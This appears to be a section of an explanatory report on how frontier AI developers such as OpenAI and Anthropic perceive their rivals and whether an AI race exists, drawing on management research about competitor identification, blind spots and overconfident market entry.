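# How AI Developers Perceive Their Rivals, and What That Does to the AI Race

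## What is a mental map of rivals, and what is an AI race?

Companies that build advanced AI watch one another and act on what they believe they see, whether that belief is accurate, out of date or wrong. The launch of ChatGPT is an example. In the autumn of 2022, OpenAI had two chat projects under way, and its officials had at one point considered releasing a chat assistant in March 2023 alongside their next large model, GPT-4. In mid-November, chief executive Sam Altman heard rumours that Anthropic, a young company founded by former OpenAI staff, was working on its own chatbot. He told his staff to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible, and OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later, on November 30. Four people familiar with the matter gave this account to Reuters, whose report Inside Retail reprinted in June 2026.

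The rumour was about half right. Anthropic did have a chatbot, but it wrote in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic released Claude to the public a few months after ChatGPT came out, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. ChatGPT had presumably helped narrow that gap, in which case OpenAI's hurry helped bring about the release that Altman was trying to beat.

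Other accounts give the rumour a smaller role. According to a February 2023 Forbes report quoted in Willison (2025), Altman and his colleagues shelved the chatbot in autumn 2022 in favour of more specialised products, then returned to it in November after those products failed to catch on inside the company. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told CNBC that the executive team spent an entire meeting debating whether to release the tool at all, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap talks about ChatGPT launch*. These accounts are compatible, because OpenAI's leaders were undecided about the product and a rumour may have settled the release date. But the Reuters sources are anonymous, and their story appeared three and a half years after the event, when the two companies were feuding in public. The story is still good evidence that the rumour mattered, but weaker evidence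 of how much.

### The mental map

A *mental map of rivals* is a decision-maker's set of beliefs about who the competitors are, how strong each one is, and what each one will do. As far as one can reconstruct Altman's map in November 2022, he believed that Anthropic was a competitor, that it could build a working chatbot, and that it would release one soon. The first two beliefs were correct, but the third, which led to a two-week deadline, was doubtful at best.

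The idea comes from management research. In *Taxonomic Mental Models in Competitor Definition*, Porac and Thomas (1989) argued that managers respond to a mental model of their surroundings, so any explanation of how a firm reacts to competition has to include what its strategists believe. Drawing on the strategy scholar Michael Porter's view that a firm needs to understand its rivals' goals, strategies, capabilities and assumptions, they pointed out that a manager must first have some image of who the rivals are. Managers cannot estimate the strength of a company they haven't thought of, and researchers call such an omission a blind spot. Some omission is unavoidable because managers cannot attend to everything. In *Competitive Groups as Cognitive Communities*, a study of Scottish knitwear makers, Porac, Thomas and Baden-Fuller (1989) called such models "only partial representations" of the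 dealings around a firm.

Economists, by contrast, have used two criteria to decide which firms compete, according to Porac and Thomas. Under the industry criterion, firms compete if they share a technology and can make similar things, as steelmakers do. Under the market criterion, they compete if customers can use one firm's product in place of the other's, so a maker of plastic car parts competes with a maker of metal ones.

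American antitrust agencies rely mainly on the market criterion, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Market Definition*, part of the federal merger guidelines, sets out a test for it. The agencies imagine that a single company sells every product in a group, and ask whether it could profitably raise the price of at least one of them, often by five percent, or worsen its terms in some other way. If so many customers would switch to something outside the group that the increase would be unprofitable, the group is too narrow to count as a market. At this step the agencies consider only how customers would respond. They can consider other suppliers' responses and possible new entrants in other parts of the analysis.

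A manager's map can differ from such a market for several reasons. First, managers may not notice every competitor. In Clark and Montgomery's *Managerial Identification of Competitors* (1999), 57 people named an average of 6.46 companies that competed with their business unit, about three of them major competitors, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Competitive Cognition*. The true number of substitutes may be far larger. Second, managers also sort competitors by other criteria. A separate qualitative study, *Managerial identification of competitors*, found that they rely more on descriptions of the product than of the customer, which is nearly the reverse of the antitrust approach. Third, a map includes expectations about the future. A laboratory with a powerful unreleased model and no sales has no market share today, yet the head of a competing laboratory might reasonably worry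 about it more than any other rival.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic regarded each other as close rivals, even though an antitrust economist might well have put a good part of the two companies' sales in separate markets. OpenAI earns much of its revenue from consumers who pay for ChatGPT, while Anthropic long concentrated on business customers.

An economist's definition of a market can be wrong, just as a manager's map of rivals can. Porac and Thomas observe that information about technologies and substitutes is usually incomplete, so industry and market boundaries are also "as much inference as fact". Comparing the map with the market is a useful check on the map, but a disagreement between them does not show which one is wrong.

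### The developers in December 2026

A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Five are American companies or parts of them. Anthropic makes Claude, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, is part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, can fund its models from its advertising business. SpaceXAI is the AI arm of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which absorbed his earlier AI company, xAI, according to *SpaceX Is an AI Company Now* (Heffernan, 2026).

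The main Chinese laboratories include Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models; DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund; and Moonshot AI, the maker of Kimi, in which Alibaba has invested. All three have released *open-weight models*. The developer of such a model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run or adapt it. These models are hard to place on a map of rivals because a developer may lose customers to any company that builds a product on one, as well as to the laboratory that trained it. How many of the Chinese laboratories count as frontier developers depends on how much distance "at or near" the frontier allows, so people who agree on every test score can still disagree about the number.

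Most of these companies also invest in, supply or buy from their rivals. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among Anthropic's backers. Several of them also sell Anthropic computing. Anthropic has committed $111 billion to Google Cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's cloud business and $31 billion to Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, an analyst's newsletter, which cites a draft of Anthropic's registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Microsoft is also OpenAI's partner and receives a share of OpenAI's revenue. SpaceX rents computing to Anthropic and Alphabet. Heffernan puts the rent from SpaceX's three tenants, two of which are its competitors, at $2.32 billion a month.

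A map that labels each company "rival" or "not a rival" would leave out most of these ties. To a Google executive, Anthropic is a competitor for users, a very large customer and an investment that gains value when Anthropic does well. Such investments do not always carry votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting shares held mainly by "strategic business partners".

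### Race dynamics

*Race dynamics* means the pressure on each developer to move faster, or take less care, because of what it thinks others are doing. Anthropic warned in its 2023 statement that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which companies or nations deploy untrustworthy AI systems. Some outside critics thought such a race had already begun. In AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety*, Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, calls the competition "a race to the bottom". The article adds that ChatGPT probably pushed others to deploy, including Google, which launched its chatbot Bard in March 2023.

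A company may launch sooner by hiring more engineers and still run every test. It may also keep to its planned date but skip some tests. The Reuters account of ChatGPT is evidence of a shortened schedule, but it contains no evidence that OpenAI dropped a safety check to meet it.

People who talk about "the AI race" often conflate three claims that each need separate evidence: that developers compete, that they believe they are in a race, and that the situation rewards racing.

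AI developers compete, and they respond to each other's successes. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved researchers onto reasoning models around late 2024, after seeing OpenAI's early success with them. A year later, after Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, became popular, OpenAI put more resources into its own, Codex. A race, in the sense that worries people, also has something like a finish line, or at least a lead that is hard to reverse. Supermarkets compete too, but their managers do not usually think that whoever is ahead on a given day will win for good.

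Whether executives believe they are in a race is part of their mental map of rivals, and their public statements are only a partial guide to it. In June 2026, hours after Anthropic announced that it had filed confidentially to go public, Altman told CNBC that there was "a race to deliver the best technology" but that OpenAI was not focused on the timing of a listing, as Westfield's *Sam Altman Weighs in on IPO Race After Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026) quotes him. But people close to the companies told Reuters that executives at both had pressed their advisers for insight into the other's listing plans, and that Altman had clashed with his finance chief over whether OpenAI could be ready on such a short timetable. OpenAI filed a week after Anthropic. Altman's conduct fits what he said about the technology but not what he said about the listing, and there his conduct seems the better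 evidence of what he believed.

Documents for investors have a different weakness. Lawyers draft them partly to warn of everything that might go wrong, so they may overstate how much a company's leaders worry about a given risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as saying that its business will lose to rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build better AI, and that it will slow down only along with the rest of the industry. That looks like a belief in a race, stated about as plainly as a company ever states one, but the filing may exaggerate it.

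The remaining claim, that the situation rewards racing, is about payoffs, and could be false even if every executive in the industry believed it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) argues that the first of the two companies to raise money on the public market would gain an immediate advantage in securing chips, data centres and talent. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) ranks Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX, but warns that the lead could be fleeting and describes a winner-take-all market as unlikely.

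The history so far partly supports each side. Anthropic held Claude back in 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT became the fastest-growing consumer application in history, and Anthropic then spent about three years catching up. But by mid-2026 Axios placed Anthropic in front, and credited its early focus on business customers more than speed. One pair of companies over four years cannot settle the question, and the advantage of being first to a much more powerful system might be very different from the advantage of being first with a chatbot. Formal models of AI races do not settle it either, since they generally assume a prize for the winner and are used to derive the consequences.

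Believing in a race is different from being rewarded for racing, and the difference affects how much would change if developers' mental maps were corrected. If racing is rewarded, a developer with a perfectly accurate picture of its rivals would still have reason to hurry, and correcting its beliefs might change little. If the reward is much smaller than executives think, part of the hurry rests on a mistake that better information could in principle remove. Real cases may well lie in between, with a real reward for speed and an exaggerated idea of how close rivals are.

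Most research on managers' mental maps of rivals comes from other industries. The studies surveyed in *MIT Sloan Management Review* covered commercial banks, small-town grocery stores, Scottish knitwear makers and pharmaceutical firms. *Competitive Categorization and Networks* (Han, 2022) lists scale and replicability among the weaknesses of research that groups competitors by what managers think. Applying the findings to AI is therefore an inference that needs to be tested against evidence from AI companies. AI developers' maps might be more accurate than a grocer's, because frontier developers are few, share investors and suppliers, and release models that outsiders constantly compare. But they might also be less accurate, because nobody at OpenAI can inspect a model that Anthropic has not released, whereas a grocer can read the prices in the shop across the road.

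## How do managers decide which firms are their competitors?

*Competitor identification* is how managers sort other organisations into competitors and non-competitors. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's summary of Clark and Montgomery's account, a manager forms an impression of another company, assigns it to a category, and uses the category as a guide to dealing with it. Few managers work through every product a customer might buy instead of theirs.

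Porac and colleagues described the process as a loop in their 1989 study of Scottish knitwear makers. Managers notice some of the signals from customers, suppliers and other producers, and interpret them using categories they already hold to form beliefs about who their competitors are and what it takes to succeed. They then act on these beliefs when they choose products, machines and distributors, and those choices affect which signals reach them next.

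### The knitwear makers of Hawick

The study covered 17 companies that made high-quality knitted outerwear, most of them around Hawick in the Scottish Borders. The researchers included a few English firms, partly because some of the Scottish firms regarded them as competitors. Over six months, they interviewed top managers at about 35 per cent of the companies (roughly six) and combined the interviews with industry data.

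The managers described their business as top-quality cashmere pullovers and cardigans for the top two to five per cent of earners in any country. When the researchers asked about competition, the managers talked mainly about one another.

The researchers asked one managing director to start with the category "textiles", divide it into types of firm, and keep dividing. He narrowed it to knitwear firms, then to makers of "fully-fashioned" classic knitwear, meaning garments shaped on the knitting machine instead of cut from knitted cloth. He then picked out the high-quality producers among them. That left four or five firms besides his own, all Scottish, and he considered only these to be competitors.

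Another director told the researchers that "the Italian industry is a different industry from ours", and said the same about Asian producers. This is surprising, because the Scottish firms accounted for about 3 per cent of European trade in knitted outerwear, while Italian firms were the largest producers in Europe, with three and a half times the volume of the British, who came second.

The managers knew that outsiders existed. When asked directly, one conceded that in a way he competed with every textile company, because they were all trying to sell clothes. Another knew of a Hong Kong manufacturer, a supplier to Ralph Lauren's Polo brand, that had copied his garments stitch for stitch. He called it "a bit of a threat" but dismissed it because the copies had missed some details. A manager can therefore know exactly what a company makes and still leave it off his list of competitors.

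### How the belief confirmed itself

*Enactment*, a term from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, is the cycle in which managers act on a belief about their market and so produce information that confirms it. In Hawick, this happened through the people who sold the jumpers.

A Scottish firm believed that it was in the business of classic knitwear, so it hired sales agents whose other lines, such as shoes or men's suits, fitted a classic image. Those agents called on shops whose customers already liked traditional clothes, and the customers' purchases showed which colours and patterns of classic jumper they preferred. The agents passed this information back to the firm's managers in Hawick, who learned a good deal about which cardigans sold but little about people who bought Italian clothes at other shops. The managers designed new variations on the classic garment for the next season,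 and the same agents took them to the same shops.

Other sources of information did little to interrupt the cycle. The firms had done almost no systematic market research. Apart from their agents, managers relied on design consultants, visits to shops and trade fairs, and each other. They met through trade associations, and some lived within walking distance of their competitors. *Managerial perceptions of competition in knitwear producers* (Paton and Wilson, 2001), based on interviews in the Shetland Isles, similarly concluded that trade association membership helped producers with marketing and cooperation but may also have limited their ability to understand and respond to market changes.

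Enactment goes further than ordinary bias because the managers' actions also changed the market. The Hawick managers believed that customers wanted subtle variations on a classic jumper, and their firms prided themselves on making very small batches. One manager said his minimum order was a single garment. Shops came to expect custom variations on classic designs, used them to stand out from other shops, and asked for more, so the firms made the belief truer by acting on it.

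Economists usually expect firms to watch one another closely when a market has only a few sellers. Porac and colleagues suggested that watching can also create a small group of rivals. Managers in a crowded trade pick a few firms to watch, and those firms watch them back, forming what the researchers called a "cognitive oligopoly". However, the evidence came from managers and industry data, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not easily tell whether the managers' picture of consumers was accurate.

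### Was the narrow map to blame for the decline?

The Hawick firms were doing well when the researchers arrived. Few had made a loss between 1972 and 1985, and they were considerably more profitable than other British knitwear producers. In 2011, Porac and colleagues revisited the case and reported a long decline. Employment in the Borders knitwear industry fell by more than 40 per cent between 1981 and 1998 and kept falling. The value added by the Scottish textile sector halved between 1995 and 2005. Some well-known Hawick firms merged with other brands or went into administration. Others came to be owned by Asian and Italian rivals, which the managers had placed in a different industry.

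The researchers had chosen the Hawick firms because the firms were successful, but in 2011 they wrote that they had come to suspect during the research that most of them would not last much longer. They had worked hard to keep the 1989 article neutral, but by then they thought the shared outlook, which they called the "Hawick Mind", had become a liability. Managers were proud of how flexible they were with small orders, while the shops told the researchers they had to bargain hard to get the garments they wanted on time. When the researchers asked about Benetton, an Italian company that had built a very successful production and logistics system, people in the industry replied that it was a different business.

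The immediate cause of the decline was probably price competition from low-wage producers in Asia. But Italian knitwear makers faced similar pressure and coped much better, so low wages elsewhere cannot be the whole explanation.

The same researchers doubted that the managers' beliefs alone could explain why the industry had so much difficulty. The firms had bought machines, hired people and organised their marketing around the conviction that they made the best fully-fashioned cashmere in the world, and a director who changed his mind about the Italians would still have had the same machines. Some firms did adapt. The Hawick Cashmere Company, for example, took up new technology and stayed competitive.

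The 2011 account calls for some caution because the researchers described their suspicion when they already knew the outcome, and they had no similar town, with the same machines but a broader list of competitors, to compare with Hawick. The timing is also a problem, because the 40 per cent fall in employment is measured from 1981 and so includes several years when the firms were profitable and growing. The managers' narrow list of competitors probably contributed to the decline, most plausibly by delaying a response to cheaper producers, but the case can't show by how much.

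### Choosing a reference group

Hawick was a small and unusually close community. Porac, Thomas and colleagues (1995), in *Rivalry and the Industry Model of Scottish Knitwear Producers*, asked more generally how firms settle on a reference group of rivals when market signals are ambiguous and producers differ greatly from one another. They found that a model with six categories of firm, based on size, technology, product style and location, best described the industry's shared understanding of who competed with whom. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, managers in this study identified an average of only seven rivals from a list of 261 possible competitors.

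Managers could have used many other attributes, but Porac and colleagues proposed that categories form around the ones that best predict the rest, which they called diagnostic. Knitting technique is an example. The cut-and-sew method is faster than full fashioning and allows production on a much larger scale, but it wastes yarn and is unsuitable for expensive cashmere. A manager who knows which technique a company uses can therefore make a fair guess at its materials, prices and scale. On this account, firms need to resemble others in their category on the diagnostic attributes, and they try to stand out on those that matter less to the classification, such as colour and pattern.

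Clark and Montgomery came from marketing, where researchers had devised many methods for identifying competitors objectively but knew relatively little about how managers did it. Their *Managerial identification of competitors* reported two studies of the attributes managers use. As described earlier, managers tend to think of a competitor in terms of its product more than its customers. This only partly fits Hawick. The director's taxonomy divided firms by what they made and how they made it, but many of the managers first described their business by how rich their customers were.

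Managers in other industries also have short lists of competitors. In one study described by MIT Sloan Management Review, bank managers thought that about five other banks followed a strategy similar to their own, and in another, grocers named about four stores as major competitors. The two studies asked slightly different questions, so the similarity in their results may be partly luck. Still, managers in this literature rarely name as many as 30 serious competitors.

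In *Getting to Know You*, Peteraf and Shanley (1997) offered a theory of why managers' lists of competitors are short and why they last. Managers cannot follow a whole industry, so they learn by watching particular firms, repeating the observations that prove useful and dropping the others. Over time, the choice of whom to watch becomes a routine, built into how the company gathers intelligence and looks for solutions to its problems. This routine can continue after the managers who started it have left. If that is right, replacing a chief executive will not necessarily change whom a company regards as its rivals.

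### Old maps in changing industries

Keeping the same list of competitors does little harm in a stable industry. *Managerial Categorization of Competitors* (Reger and Palmer, 1996) examined what happens when the industry changes. Its first study looked at how strategists categorised competitors during the great upheaval that followed deregulation. Deregulation had changed the market's boundaries, but managers still relied on the old ones. The old boundaries influenced both automatic judgments, which people make quickly and without much thought, and controlled judgments, which people reason through, though the effect on automatic judgments was stronger.

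Deliberate thought seems to help, but only partly. Reger and Palmer advised managers to collect new information from many sources and to actively discard their old mental maps, which suggests that they did not expect new information to be enough.

Their second study compared three research projects on financial intermediaries that together spanned eight years. As change in the industry accelerated, managers' views of the competition became more diverse, and executives at competing firms tended to see the same market quite differently. This finding and the first can both be true, because managers can hold on to an outdated view of the market for different lengths of time and replace it with different views. Hawick, where everyone agreed, may have been typical mainly of old and settled industries. AI is neither old nor settled, so AI executives might be expected to disagree about who competes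 with whom. A later section compares the rivals they list, which is one way to check.

### From noticing a rival to acting

Managers do not necessarily respond to every firm they consider a competitor. In the strategy scholar Ming-Jer Chen's awareness-motivation-capability framework, a firm must be aware of a rival and its actions, motivated to respond, and capable of responding. Motivation usually means that the firm's managers expect a substantial gain from acting or a substantial loss from not acting.

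Chen, Su and Tsai applied the scheme in *Competitive tension* (2007). Competitive tension is the strain between a firm and a particular rival that is likely to make the firm act against that rival. They measured perceived tension from assessments by managers and other industry stakeholders. They found that perceived tension depended on the relative scale of the two firms, how many competitive attacks the rival had made, and the rival's capability to contest the market. These factors mattered both separately and in combination.

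The scheme helps make sense of the director whom the Hong Kong manufacturer had copied. He was aware of the company and had studied its work closely, but he lacked motivation because he thought the copies were not good enough to take his customers. He would have learned little from more market research. By contrast, OpenAI seems to have met all the conditions in November 2022. Altman had heard about Anthropic's chatbot, he apparently thought it mattered who released first, and his company already had chat projects under way.

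Managers can make mistakes at any of these points. They may fail to notice a rival, or notice it and misjudge what it will do. The next section covers the separate research literature on errors in predicting rivals' decisions.

### Do shared maps simply follow real boundaries?

A sceptic could object that this account overstates the role of psychology. Perhaps the Hawick directors agreed about their competitors because they were right. Someone who wants a £450 Scottish cashmere cardigan may never consider a cheap cut-and-sewn pullover, and the machines that made the pullover could not have made the cardigan. If managers' maps only summarise facts like these, an economist could skip the interviews and study substitution directly.

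Some evidence supports this view. Carroll, Porac and Thomas (1993), in *A Heuristic Approach to Interdisciplinary Theory Development*, reported that different theoretical approaches to grouping firms converge in stable industries, and Scottish knitwear was one of their examples. Reger and Huff (1993), in *Strategic Groups*, found that people in an industry share perceptions of which firms have similar strategies. Shared perceptions fit both explanations, since people may agree because they see the same facts or because they talk to one another.

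One reply is that the boundary around classic knitwear was real by the 1980s partly because the firms had enacted it through decades of investment and marketing. A match between managers' map of their competitors and the market therefore does not prove that the market came first. In *Categories and competition*, Cattani, Porac and Thomas made the related argument that strategists respond to hard evidence, such as how far customers switch between products when prices change, but interpret it through categories that their industry takes for granted, and sometimes introduce new ones.

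This reply is hard to refute, which is both a strength and a weakness. Porac and colleagues conceded in 2011 that when beliefs shape investments and investments shape beliefs, almost any causal order seems plausible. A better test would compare managers' lists of competitors with an independent measure of competition.

*Hits and Misses* (Baum and Lant, 2003) compared how Manhattan hotel managers identified their competitors with what actually influenced competition. The managers looked for hotels similar to their own in location, price and size, all of which do affect competition. But they misjudged how much each factor mattered, and put too much emphasis on nearby hotels. As a result, they drew the boundaries of competition somewhat inaccurately, even though there were real boundaries to observe.

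Gur and Greckhamer's 2019 review of research on competitor identification distinguishes three views of who a firm's competitors are: the firms that resemble it, the firms its customers consider as alternatives, or the firms its managers perceive as competitors. In a larger hotel study, *Financial consequences of competitive set choice* (2020), Hesford, Hoffmann and colleagues built on this review by comparing all three views for 312 hotels in one American metropolitan area. For resemblance, they picked the six hotels closest to each hotel in size, price and location. For the customers' view, they picked six hotels that people who looked at a given hotel on TripAdvisor had also viewed. For the managers' view, they used a benchmarking company's records of which hotels each hotel had chosen to monitor.

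The lists had little in common. The researchers measured overlap as the number of hotels on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The managers' lists overlapped with the customers' lists by about 24 per cent on average, and with the lists of similar hotels by less than 15 per cent. This formula somewhat overstates the disagreement, because two lists of six that share two hotels, a third of each, overlap by only 20 per cent. Even so, a typical manager was watching only about two of the six hotels that customers compared with his own.

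| Comparison with the hotels a manager chose to monitor | Average overlap | Hotels with no overlap at all |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels that customers also viewed | 23.6% | 16 of 312 |
| Hotels most similar in size, price and location | 14.5% | 71 of 312 |

The managers did not agree with each other either. When one hotel monitored another, the second monitored the first only about 55 per cent of the time. Some of this asymmetry may be accurate, since a big hotel can take guests from a small one and be barely affected by the small one's efforts. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that all managers see the same market boundary.

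Hesford and colleagues found modest financial differences. A hotel whose list of competitors overlapped ten percentage points more with the customers' list charged about $1.12 more per room per night, but its revenue per available room was not significantly different. The researchers inferred that profits were probably higher, because a hotel that earns the same revenue from fewer guests spends less on cleaning and energy, but they had no direct data on profit. The higher prices may also reflect better management, since good managers may both choose better lists and set better prices. The study controlled for management quality using guest ratings, which are only a rough proxy.

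The sceptic is partly right, because managers' lists are related to real competition and may match it quite well in old, stable industries. The findings that have held up best across the three views are that managers watch few firms, choose firms similar to their own, and make noticeably different choices from their customers. The evidence that a better list makes a firm more successful is weaker.

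Most of this research also stays inside one narrowly defined industry, a limitation Han noted, citing Gur and Greckhamer. Han instead grouped American high-technology firms by news coverage, placing two companies together if articles tended to mention them with the same other companies. These groups were associated with firms' inclination to compete, whereas similarity in the firms' characteristics had only a limited correlation with it. This suggests that in technology, a list of the companies that look most alike would be a poor guide to who is competing. However, news reports combine actual events with the opinions of executives and journalists, so the result does not specifically validate managers' maps of their competitors.

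Foreign competitors caused the knitwear makers most of their trouble. *Competitor identification, perceived environmental uncertainty, and firm performance* notes that there is still little understanding of why some firms are better at identifying domestic rivals than foreign ones. It also proposes that the uncertainty managers perceive around them affects how many competitors they identify.

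## Why do firms overlook some competitors and misread others?

A manager can overlook a competitor entirely, or notice it but misjudge its strength or its next decision. Researchers call both mistakes blind spots, but the remedies differ. A company that has missed a rival needs to look more widely, while one that has misjudged a rival may already be following it closely. The Hawick directors overlooked Italian knitwear, but most of the experiments on the subject study people who know they have rivals and still misjudge them.

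### Leaving out what rivals will decide

Zajac and Bazerman (1991), in *Blind Spots in Industry and Competitor Analysis*, argued that decision makers typically have blind spots about competitors' contingent decisions, meaning how a competitor will respond to the firm or to conditions they both face. They suggested that these blind spots might explain why industries keep building too much capacity, why new businesses fail and why companies overpay for acquisitions.

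Overcapacity is the simplest example of firms overlooking their competitors. Suppose five paper companies see that customers will soon want 100,000 tonnes a year more than existing mills can make. Each concludes that it could sell everything a new 50,000-tonne mill produced, which is true if no more than one other company builds one. If all five build, they will add 250,000 tonnes. Each will have judged demand correctly but overlooked that the other four were planning for the same customers. A later section covers whether AI companies' spending on data centres fits this pattern.

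A firm's entry into a market can fail in much the same way. The newcomer calculates its profits at the prices established firms charge today, but those firms cut their prices when it arrives.

For acquisitions, the likely mechanism is the winner's curse. *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) traced it to bidders' failure to consider what winning would imply about the other bidders' estimates. Suppose five companies bid for a business without knowing that it is worth $100 million. Their estimates are $80 million, $90 million, $100 million, $110 million and $120 million, so on average they are right. Each bids 10 per cent below its estimate to leave room for a profit. The most optimistic company wins with a bid of $108 million and loses $8 million. Before bidding, it should have considered that if it won, the other four had probably valued the business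 lower.

All these problems can have other causes. A recession can leave an industry with too much capacity even if every firm anticipated its rivals' plans, and a firm may build early to discourage its rivals from building. An acquirer may pay a premium because it expects to save money by merging two head offices. The plausibility of Zajac and Bazerman's explanation depends on whether managers neglect their rivals' decisions.

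### How often do managers think about reactions?

*Reasoning About Competitive Reactions* (Montgomery, Moore and Urbany, 2003) reports two studies of what managers consider when making decisions. In the first, business students asked managers who had recently changed a price or introduced a new product what they had considered before deciding, and completed 101 interviews. In the second, 47 executives in a business simulation listed the factors they would consider when choosing a market segment, raising an advertising budget or cutting a price.

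Across the two studies, 89 per cent of managers mentioned factors inside their own company, such as costs and capacity, 82 per cent mentioned customers, and 56 per cent mentioned competitors' past or current behaviour. Only 16 per cent mentioned what competitors might do in future, and 6 per cent mentioned how competitors might react to the decision.

Managers thought about competitors' reactions somewhat more in pricing decisions, but only 5 per cent of those who described a past pricing decision said they had considered them. When interviewers asked what they would consider in a similar decision today, 18 per cent mentioned competitors' reactions, and several regretted not having considered them the first time.

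These figures probably exaggerate the neglect, because the interviewers asked open questions and a manager who had briefly considered rivals' reactions might not have mentioned it. But few executives in the second study mentioned reactions either, even though they knew that their competitors' decisions would affect their results.

Montgomery and colleagues then showed the results to 96 other experienced managers and asked for explanations. Most of the managers found the results plausible. Some said information about competitors was hard to get, but far more said predicting their reactions had little value. Internal figures were more certain and made decisions easier to justify to colleagues. About 81 per cent mentioned some aspect of the firm's culture, such as its focus on short-term returns. Only 2 per cent suggested that competitors' decisions made little difference.

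The neglect may therefore be partly deliberate. A manager who can forecast costs to within 2 per cent but can only guess at a rival's response might sensibly focus on costs. The researchers acknowledged that such behaviour might sometimes be optimal. The neglect becomes a blind spot when the manager could have predicted the rival's response reasonably well and it would have changed the decision.

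### Missed reactions and imagined ones

Managers may not notice a competitor's reaction even after it has happened. Clark and Montgomery (1996) studied this in *Perceiving Competitive Reactions*, using an earlier version of the same simulation, in which five teams run competing firms in an invented industry. The players were 61 Stanford business students and 100 executives from a European multinational, divided into 35 teams. In each period from the third onwards, the teams wrote down whether they were reacting to any competitor and whether they had noticed any competitor reacting to them.

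The researchers then compared what each team perceived with what its competitors had reported one period earlier, and sorted the resulting 510 comparisons into four cells.

| | Firm perceived a reaction | Firm perceived no reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Competitor reacted | True positive: 26 | False negative: 97 |
| Competitor did not react | False positive: 49 | True negative: 338 |

The teams noticed 26 of the 123 real reactions, or 21 per cent. When they believed they had seen a reaction, they were right 35 per cent of the time. Clark and Montgomery described the overall accuracy of 71 per cent as "passable but hardly sterling", which seems generous. Most competitors were not reacting, so a team that never reported a reaction would have been right 76 per cent of the time.

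Some of the errors may be in record-keeping. A team could notice a reaction and not write it down, or react to a competitor and forget to report it. The researchers also suggested that teams might have reported only large reactions.

Teams that missed more of their competitors' reactions performed worse. In the researchers' final model, which controlled for each team's budget, starting position and industry, each additional missed reaction was associated with performance about a fifth of a standard deviation lower. Perceiving reactions that hadn't happened was not associated with a comparable drop. Late in the game, teams that perceived more reactions did better, whether or not the reactions were real. Clark and Montgomery concluded that a little paranoia may help, and advised firms in doubt to assume that a competitor did react. The result could also mean that attentive teams both reported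 more reactions and played better.

The same article gives a reason to be careful with this advice. A firm that acts on a false positive wastes resources on a threat that does not exist, and may also provoke a harmless competitor into fighting. Suppose a company sees a rival's price cut as an attack and cuts its own prices in reply, when the rival was only clearing old stock. The rival now has a real reason to respond, and the company will probably take that response as proof that it was right. This is another example of enactment, because the company's mistaken belief helped create the conflict.

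Clark and Montgomery argued that this could happen but did not test it. They related each team's perceptions to its own performance one period later, so their analysis would not reveal a price war that took longer to develop, or any harm to the other teams. Their case for paranoia is therefore strongest where false alarms do little harm and that harm falls on the firm that raises them.

### Why people enter contests they should expect to lose

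People who start businesses tend to be very confident. *Making Sense of Overconfidence in Market Entry* (Cain, Moore and Haran, 2015) cites interviews that Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg conducted with nearly 3,000 entrepreneurs in the 1980s, in which 81 per cent put their chance of success at 70 per cent or higher and a third said they were certain to succeed. They may have overestimated their own abilities or given too little thought to their competitors.

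Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, used an experiment to test whether confidence in one's own skill leads too many people to enter a market. In each round, 12 to 16 players decided simultaneously, without talking to each other, whether to enter a market that had room for only a few winners. Players who stayed out won and lost nothing. The highest-ranked entrants, up to the market's capacity, shared $50, with more for the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. The ranks were random in some rounds and in others depended on how well players did in a test of skill, such as a trivia quiz, taken after the entry decisions.

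Take a round with a capacity of four, in which the top four entrants receive $20, $15, $10 and $5. If *E* players enter, and *E* is at least four, their combined profit in dollars is

50 − 10 × (*E* − 4).

With nine entrants, total profit is zero, so the average entrant loses money only if more than nine enter. If 11 enter, seven of them lose $10 each, and the group as a whole loses $20, or about $1.80 per entrant.

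Suppose that one of the 11 is better at quizzes than three quarters of students, and knows it. If the other ten were ordinary students, each would have a one-in-four chance of beating her. She would finish in the top four about 78 per cent of the time and could expect to make nearly $6. But the other ten volunteered for the experiment and then chose to enter, and many presumably did so because they are good at quizzes too. If they are as good as she is, her chance of finishing in the top four is only four in 11, and she should expect to lose about $1.80.

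She judged her own skill accurately, but she estimated her chances from that alone and ignored that the other entrants were skilled too. This mistake is called *reference group neglect*.

The experiment's results fit this account. Players were more willing to enter when skill determined the ranks than when chance did, so a taste for gambling cannot fully explain their choices. They also expected to make money while the other entrants lost it. To test for reference group neglect, Camerer and Lovallo told volunteers for some sessions in advance that skill would affect their earnings, which should have attracted stronger players. In those sessions even more players entered, and their combined payoffs were negative in most rounds, according to *Overconfidence*, a chapter in Jason Collins's online notes on behavioural economics. The players had good reason to expect strong opponents, which should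 have made them more cautious.

Real founders seem to reason in a similar way. In *What Competition?*, Moore, Oesch and Zietsma (2007) studied entrepreneurs, participants in a market-entry experiment, and professionals who had considered starting a firm but decided against it. All three groups based their decisions mainly on their own competence, or lack of it, and paid relatively little attention to the strength of the competition.

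This habit can also keep people out of a market. Someone who finds an industry difficult may stay away without considering that others find it difficult too. In Moore and colleagues' experiment, too many people entered only when the industry looked easy to compete in.
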